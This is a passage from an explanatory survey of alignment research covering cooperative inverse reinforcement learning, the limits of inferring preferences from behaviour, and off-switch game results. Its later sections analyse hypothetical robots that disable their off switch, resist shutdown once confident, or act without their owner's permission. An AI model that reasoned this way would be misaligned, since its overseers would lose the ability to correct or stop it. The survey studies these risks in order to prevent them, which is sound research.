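| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a real sandwich in the room instead of fooling the camera | 0 |
| Conservative concepts | Make an ordinary screwdriver, not a tiny one that barely counts | 0 |
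| Impact measures | Avoid large side effects | 0 |
| Mild optimization | Stop when the goal is achieved well enough | 0 |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove reasons to deceive operators or compete for resources | 0 |

The introduction cites a sixth post by Christiano to support the demand that safety methods keep working as systems become more capable. The acknowledgements thank him for "seeding many of the initial ideas" and name informed oversight and human imitation as the two problems he influenced strongly. This is an unusually specific record of where a paper's ideas came from. Any influence he had on the last five areas would have come through conversation.

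Impact measures can penalise useful actions, because these have large effects too. A machine asked to build a house for a homeless family shouldn't demolish the neighbours' houses for materials. One proposal is to predict what the world will be like if the machine carries out its plan and if it does nothing, and to penalise the difference. But the family's new life is part of that difference, so the machine could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow from the finished house, since these are usually the reason for building it. They admitted that this would exempt a later collapse caused by bad design and penalise harmless spending on materials.

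Mild optimization is meant to keep a machine from pursuing its goal too hard. Setting a target it only has to meet, not exceed, doesn't ensure this. A machine whose goal is a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips might adopt the first plan that qualifies, and that plan could be to make as many as physically possible. Taylor had proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions.

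Suppose again that Christiano's overseer Hugh badly overrates about a thousand of a billion possible actions, so that the top-rated action is probably one of them. A quantilizer picks at random from the ten million top-rated actions. Even if all thousand overrated actions are in that group, its chance of picking one is about 1 in 10,000.

More generally, any action is at most 100 times as likely to be picked from the best 1% as from the full range, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a random action. This protects people only if random actions are very safe. The best 1% must also be good enough for the task, which is doubtful for the agenda's example of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. Taylor and colleagues saw choosing a suitable range of actions as the method's main problem.

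### Common ground and disagreements

All four texts address the danger that a machine will follow its instructions or pursue a high score without doing what people want. They all propose that machines learn from people at least some of what people want, and none relies on longer instructions as the remedy for advanced systems.

They disagree about how far to rely on that learning. Taylor and colleagues welcomed the work of Evans and his co-authors as a start on the problem of irrational behaviour, but they wanted protection that would still work if the machine inferred wrongly. A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer to people, but it loses that reason if it becomes confidently wrong. If it concluded that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, it might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

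The other disagreement is about evidence. Evans and colleagues tested their program on simple everyday choices, and Dietterich and Horvitz hoped to extend the testing and monitoring that engineers already used for aircraft. The survey includes an argument that the problem of control changes fundamentally once machines surpass people, so researchers need convincing deductive arguments before they can learn much from experiments. Taylor and colleagues were open to experiments, and suggested video games with exploitable glitches as a test of mild optimization. But they rejected any solution that depends on the machine failing to discover some fact or strategy. By that standard, a monitor that prevents every accident in today's cars would be inadequate if a more capable system could learn to evade it.

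## Formal results on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Proving anything about how a machine will treat a person requires exact definitions of the machine, the person and what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provided such definitions for value alignment. Russell, a co-author, had made this framework the first objective of his grant proposal, and the paper acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute and the new Berkeley centre.

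### Two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use IRL is to have a robot infer a person's reward function and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan. The obvious one is that a robot that learned from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the drinker's reward.

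The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her, but efficient demonstrations often leave out what a learner needs. Someone who makes coffee quickly won't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would stop to explain, but in standard IRL the robot may misread such detours. If she opens a cupboard only to show what is inside, the robot may infer that she likes opening cupboards. The robot also can't ask questions as a good pupil would, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

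### The parts of the game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes the human and the robot players on the same team. A CIRL game consists of these elements:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot, and R alone is the reward function. The paper shows what each element does through a small example in which the human and the robot make office supplies.

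| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human has, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items always join the pile |
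| Θ | The possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants | Any number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for each new paperclip and 1 − θ for each new staple |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and values of θ | No items yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count fully |

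The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, they observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot can base its choices only on past states and actions, so it can't infer θ from its rewards.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies earns the highest expected total reward. Because the human and the robot share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning separately.

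Before cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Fern and colleagues studied assistants that don't know a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no reason to teach the assistant. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which extends assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, credits both Fern's group and the CIRL group with introducing them.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

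Finding the best pair of policies looks very difficult, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. Planning for a team whose members see different things is known in general as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and general methods for solving one take time that grows doubly exponentially. Much of the difficulty comes from private histories. If a team member can make any of ten observations at each step, there are ten million possible histories after seven steps, and a teammate may have to allow for all of them.

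In a CIRL game the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove their main theorem, that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP, a decision problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it as evidence comes in. The POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. A game with 100 world states and five possible values of θ therefore gives a POMDP with 500 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

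The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4, and otherwise make one of each". The human knows θ, so she can apply the rule. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, with the same expected reward, so the coordinator's best plan yields the best pair.

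Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief. If ten small hints and one clear signal would lead to the same state and the same belief, the robot can act the same way in both cases.

The theorem describes what perfectly coordinated players could achieve, but a robot's designer cannot arrange that coordination. The coordinator has to instruct both players before the human sees θ, and nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this "clearly infeasible in reality" and left open how two independent players might coordinate. They suggested the solutions could still help train people to be better teachers.

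### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game, the human acts first and the robot then acts alone. The robot's expected reward depends only on m, its average estimate of θ. Making 90 paperclips is worth 90m, making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), and making 50 of each is worth 50. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

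Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human likes paperclips very slightly more. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, one of each is worth 1.00 and two staples are worth 0.96. An expert who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. The total reward is:

0.52 × (2 + 90) = 47.84

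Now suppose she makes one of each. An expert would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot settles on 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The total is then:

1 + 50 = 51

She loses 0.04 in her own round, but the robot's round improves by 3.2.

By the same comparison, she should send this signal, making one of each, when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. One of each leads to a total of 51. Two paperclips lead to 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92, and two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92.

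The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows the human's policy. If the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot's average estimate of θ is still 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, θ must lie between 51/92 and 1, so the average estimate is about 0.78 and the robot still does best by making paperclips. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. A single counterexample is enough to prove this, but the gain from signalling in this game is small. An expert and the robot earn an average of 69 over all values of θ, and signalling adds about 0.27 because it helps only when θ is close to 0.5.

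### An experiment with a simulated teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a grid navigation problem. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half of the time, after which the robot started again from a random position and steered itself. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map. Both players knew the points, but only the human knew the weights, which could be positive or negative.

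The robot learned with maximum-entropy IRL, a method that assumes people are more likely to take better routes. One simulated human was an expert who simply took the most rewarding route. The other was a teacher who chose the route τ with the highest value of:

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the route, where φ(τ) adds up the features she meets. The second term penalizes routes that would mislead the robot, where φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with her weights. η sets how much she cares about teaching. In one case with two rewarding areas, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map.

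The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both humans on each, once with three features and once with ten. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, and used two other measures of how far its inferences were from the truth. The teacher did better on all three (F > 962, p < 0.0001). An F this high means the difference was very consistent, but it doesn't show how large the difference was.

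A follow-up experiment varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that have the same best route.

The teacher's program took account of how the robot learned, an advantage that real people lack. The experiment shows how much a well-informed teacher could help, but not whether people would teach this way.

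### Solving larger games

The 2016 reduction kept the number of hidden states small but gave the coordinator a huge number of options. Each option pairs one of the robot's |Aᴿ| actions with a rule that assigns the human an action for every possible θ, and there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to avoid listing the rules.

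Their method works backwards from the end of the game. When it evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot will respond to each thing the human might do. The human knows θ, so the program can calculate her best action directly and discard the rest:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

Here σ is a plan in which the robot first does aᴿ and then follows the plan v(aᴴ), which depends on the human's observed action aᴴ. The hidden state s includes θ, α_σ(s) is the total reward expected from the plan in that state, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Malik and colleagues proved that the method still finds the best policy. The human also no longer has to be perfectly rational, because a designer can replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability of each.

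They tested the method on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, each player can prepare either one or do nothing, so the robot has three options at each step. The coordinator's number of options grows quickly with the number of recipes.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time with the 2016 reduction | Time with the 2018 method |
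|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Larger games also showed more clearly what teaching looks like. In one, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't tell the robot which. In the optimal solution, she starts on the tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. Across several versions of the game, a human and robot following the optimal solution always made the right meal, while a pair using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

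Most of this advantage seems to come from the human. Malik and colleagues paired different simulated humans with robots trained to expect different human behaviour. When the human taught, teams made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she made random errors. When she didn't teach, they made it about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was error-prone. The robot's training mattered less. Robots trained to expect a rational human who didn't teach did about as well on average as those trained to expect a teacher.

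A pilot study with 12 people gave some evidence that real people teach too. They did significantly better with the CIRL robot only in the hardest version, with five recipes, but ten of the 12 preferred that robot. The researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, so the label may have affected their opinions. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

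Even with the faster method, most realistic games still cannot be solved exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games that a robot can solve exactly by planning one step ahead, because one well-chosen human action reveals the goal. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs a block on the side next, while the other needs one on the side and one on top, in either order.

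An IRL robot may never learn her goal in time. Let b be its initial probability for the shape she wants. She puts a block on the side, which is the only good move for her shape but one of two equally good moves for the other. The robot's new probability is:

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.3, this comes to only 0.46, so the robot still chooses the wrong shape and completes it by putting a block on top. If she puts a block on top herself, the robot adds one on the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't prevent this, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

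A robot that expects her to teach it reasons instead that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block on the side must mean the first shape. This makes the robot much easier to correct, but also easier to mislead by accident. A person who wants the other shape and puts a block on the side without thinking about the robot could end up with the wrong one. For this reason, some researchers have doubted that robots should expect teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that expecting teaching gives people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

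*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version of the game in which the human and the assistant each learn a policy over time, using efficient algorithms that do not solve the game exactly. The guarantee compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

### What both players must already know

All the solutions so far depend on the game's definition, in which the human knows θ and θ stays the same. People choosing a career or a house often don't know what they want until they have seen the options, so this first version of the game doesn't describe them.

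The definition also requires that the prior, P₀, gives some probability to the truth. The office-supplies game would break this requirement if the human's desk were full and every new item were a nuisance. No θ between 0 and 1 describes this preference, because each of them gives new items a positive total value. The robot would make at least 90 more items whatever she did. A longer game wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, and the robot would only grow more confident about which kind of stationery she wants.

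Taylor and colleagues feared this confident error. It matters for the later work on when a machine allows itself to be switched off, because that work relies on the robot staying uncertain. A designer can widen the prior, but this makes the game harder to solve, and nobody can be sure that the prior includes every possibility.

The third assumption is that the robot knows the human's policy, meaning what she would do for each value of θ. In a CIRL solution, this lets the robot draw inferences about θ from her actions, but a robot dealing with real people isn't given their policies.

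### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that, without further assumptions, a robot cannot learn from people's behaviour both what they want and how well they pursue it.

They described a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that produces π for every reward function.

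If a woman orders tea every morning, she may like tea and be good at getting what she likes, she may hate tea and always choose what she likes least, or she may have no preferences and order tea out of habit. All three explanations fit every cup she will ever order, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann even allowed their observer to know the person's entire policy from the start. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she answers sincerely.

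IRL already had a milder problem of this kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if an observer knows that a person plans almost perfectly, the person's behaviour determines her reward function only up to a "potential", a value attached to each state. Roughly, one could add points for entering the kitchen and subtract them for leaving, and her best choices would stay the same. This is often harmless, since a robot acting in the same environment would make the same choices with either function. It can do damage if the robot weights the future differently from the person it watched, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows.

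The ambiguity about rationality is much worse, because the candidate reward functions include exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by applying Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any such program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. With a few more lines, it can build one of the strange explanations, such as a planner that ignores rewards, so these explanations are always close to the simplest available. Putting a minus sign in front of both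 the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

They also conjectured that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the strange ones. For instance, the true planner would have to account for why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

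### Replies to the impossibility result

One critic objected that the argument would rule out physics too. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, but could instead propose a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. The critic added that the true explanation of a person can be very complicated and still be the simplest one that produces her behaviour.

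This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it has less force against the rest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that it hardly matters which of two physical theories is true if they make the same predictions, but it matters a great deal which account of a person's preferences is true. "She loves tea" and "she hates tea and always chooses badly" predict the same orders, but a helpful robot should bring her tea in the first case and keep it away in the second. A short rule, such as "people usually choose better than chance", would exclude the second explanation, but that rule is itself an assumption about rationality, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs. They called such assumptions normative and thought that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

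Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the result and asked how little a program has to assume. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to optimal or that the program already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They simulated 12 kinds of people on small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind planned and used this to infer their rewards. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

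Networks that learned how the person plans scored about 86% on average if they started from near-optimal planning, and 89.5% if they were given some of the rewards. A network that modelled the person as optimal scored 67%, and one that modelled the person as making random errors scored about 80%. Without the near-optimal starting point or any known rewards, the score of the network that learned planning fell to about 3% or less, which illustrates the impossibility result in practice.

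Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because neural networks were poor planners. For people who were optimal, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, against about 87% for the networks. But the exact program did very badly with some people who made random errors, and it averaged 72% over all 12 kinds of people. The case for learning how people plan is therefore somewhat stronger than their conclusion suggests, at least for simulated people.

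*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the standard models of behaviour. It gives exact conditions under which a person's behaviour can differ from the model an observer assumes without leading the observer to false conclusions about her reward function.

Irrationality can even help an observer who understands it to infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person stands near a dangerous hole and can try for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which does reveal it. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would still learn something from her choice, but might also wrongly conclude that she didn't mind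 falling in.

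## Formal results on when a machine accepts being switched off

In a CIRL game, a robot works for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. The Berkeley researchers soon asked whether such a robot would let that person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee.

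MIRI researchers had tried adjusting the machine's goal, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for the machine to leave the switch alone.

### Act, ask or switch off

The robot in the game is considering a single action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act without asking her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow the action, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

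The robot's incentive to defer is:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. The first term is the expected value of deferring, and the second is the higher of the expected values of acting and switching off. If Δ is positive, deferring is the robot's best option.

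A rational human allows the robot's action if its value to the human, U, is at least 0, and otherwise switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot's incentive to leave this decision to the human, Δ, is then never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

Suppose a robot can book a holiday that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

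Booking at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So Δ is 4, which is exactly the expected loss that the owner prevents by stopping the bad bookings.

The theorem is a version of an older result in decision theory: free information never makes a decision worse on average, and it helps whenever it might change the choice. The owner switches the robot off 40% of the time, but only when the holiday is a bad one, so the owner's decision gives the robot information about whether U is positive. A random failure would give it no such information. If lightning shut the robot down 40% of the time before it could book, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than booking at once.

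### Human mistakes and the robot's confidence

People do not always press the switch at the right time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They thought it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch", because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real fault.

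Suppose the holiday robot's owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the holiday is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. As the robot learns about its owner's tastes and becomes more confident that she will like the holiday, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the holiday is good | Value of booking at once | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Δ with that owner | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
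|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

In each row, the robot defers only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. This rule is sensible if the robot's confidence is accurate, since a robot that is right 95% of the time should not normally give way to someone who is right 90% of the time. But an overconfident robot following the same rule would ignore people who are more likely to be right.

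Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. When it is close to 0 she is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly 45% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 12% of the time when 10 are at stake and about 0.2% of the time when 30 are. The holiday robot would defer to her at 60% or 80% confidence but not at 95%. Because she errs less when more is at stake, the model suits a distracted adult better than a toddler, who would be no more reliable in an emergency.

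For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the gain from her decisions depending on U, and π′(U) measures how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random, without regard to U. With a rational human and a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 10 gives Δ = 3.91 − 0.84 = 3.07. A standard deviation of 1 gives only 0.054 − 0.046 = 0.008, so a robot that is fairly sure of the action's value gains almost nothing by asking.

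A designer might therefore want to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less useful to its customers. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that ignores evidence about a customer is bad at picking which action to propose.

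### Strict and permissive owners

Assuming a bell curve and a noisily rational human simplifies the mathematics but is often unrealistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed any beliefs about U and any pattern of human mistakes. They proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

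Mistakes of different kinds therefore have different effects. Let x be the probability that the owner stops a good holiday and y the probability that she allows a bad one. At 60% confidence, deferring is worth:

6 − 6x − 4y

If a permissive owner allows every good holiday and 90% of the bad ones, deferring is worth 2.4, so the robot still asks her. If a strict owner stops every bad holiday and 70% of the good ones, deferring is worth only 1.8, so the robot books without asking. Booking without asking gives the better average result, but it is awkward for a safety engineer because the robot bypasses the owner who would have stopped every bad booking.

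### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game involves a single decision and takes the robot's beliefs as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order in every round. The robot can follow the order or do something else, and it uses her orders to learn what she wants.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In that case, her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her behaviour, so the robot can't improve on it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot learns to tell them apart from her preferences, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned. It eventually gained most from disobeying the most error-prone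 humans, but took longer to learn what they wanted.

These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. For example, if a coffee robot's model covers taste and price but not caffeine, and its owner orders decaf in the evening, the robot will conclude that she has mistakenly chosen worse coffee at a higher price and bring her an espresso. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including extra features.

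Milli and colleagues also suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether an estimate of the human's preferences from that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the estimation method they recommended, the actions should nearly always match if the robot's model is adequate. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

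### A sign error in the reward function

The trial period can't detect every fault. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats two different actions as the same. If the robot can't distinguish "stop" from "slow down", it will record every order to stop as an order to slow down. Its predictions of its owner will then appear perfect in its own records, and it may never stop again once the trial ends.

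Carey mainly objects to the assumption that the robot knows the human's reward function apart from one unknown number, θ. In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so its value is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ.

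There is a 5% chance that the robot has the fault and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This lowers her average result by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so she expects to lose overall. Adding an off switch that she can press after the robot has begun the risky action doesn't help, because the robot is sure that continuing is better and ignores her.

Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the other action. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. However, the faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. A generous reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Another option is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would expect for carrying on. This works if avoiding the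 switch has a slight disadvantage, but fails if avoiding it brings any benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Carey concluded that developers should put the shutdown command in a small, separate module that they can check rigorously, and design the rest of the system to have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought this was feasible within the CIRL framework.

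Carey's example shows that the theorem doesn't protect against errors the robot isn't uncertain about. This is a serious limitation, because people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong that the designers did not foresee. Carey chose the probabilities himself, so the example doesn't show how often such faults would occur.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. Yudkowsky's best-known objection to relying on uncertainty, the problem of "fully updated deference", is about this possibility.

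Suppose the holiday robot's owner makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 5.5. If the robot could instead disable its switch and learn for certain from her old travel diaries whether she would like the holiday, it could expect 6, minus any value lost by doing the research. It would therefore prefer the diaries if that loss were less than 0.5.

Once a robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no further reason to defer. If its initial assumptions ruled out what people actually want, it will have settled on a wrong goal and will treat attempts to stop it as mistakes. A sufficiently capable robot might also foresee that it will eventually know enough to decide alone, and resist being switched off so that it can reach that point.

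Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips. It could ask people about the colour forever without learning that they don't want the paperclips.

A designer might try to preserve the robot's uncertainty by making it believe that it can't learn people's goals from their behaviour. The robot would then have no reason to respond when someone tries to switch it off, because pressing the switch is also behaviour.

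The objection is weaker if the robot's initial assumptions include the truth about what people want. Once such a robot has learned all it can, it knows what they want, and they have much less need to switch it off. They might still need to if they knew something else that it didn't, such as that a bridge on its route had collapsed. Fully updated deference is therefore mostly a problem for robots with the wrong initial assumptions, such as Carey's faulty robot or an office-supplies robot whose assumptions don't allow for a full desk.

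A robot can also remain uncertain after learning. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) robot stayed unsure of the goal however rational the person was. But if it initially considered the wrong shape much more likely, its uncertainty didn't help the person correct it.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot may do best to act without permission even if the human never makes a mistake.

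In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
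|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which type of code the assistant has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average from always asking is 1.

The user and the assistant both do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer that any code it asks about is modern, so she refuses when the version is 1.0 and agrees when it is 2.0. The average result rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, even though the assistant bypasses her in half of all cases.

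If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, it could ask every time and she would always decide correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that a robot able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also constructed games with limited communication in which adding one message to the robot's vocabulary changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

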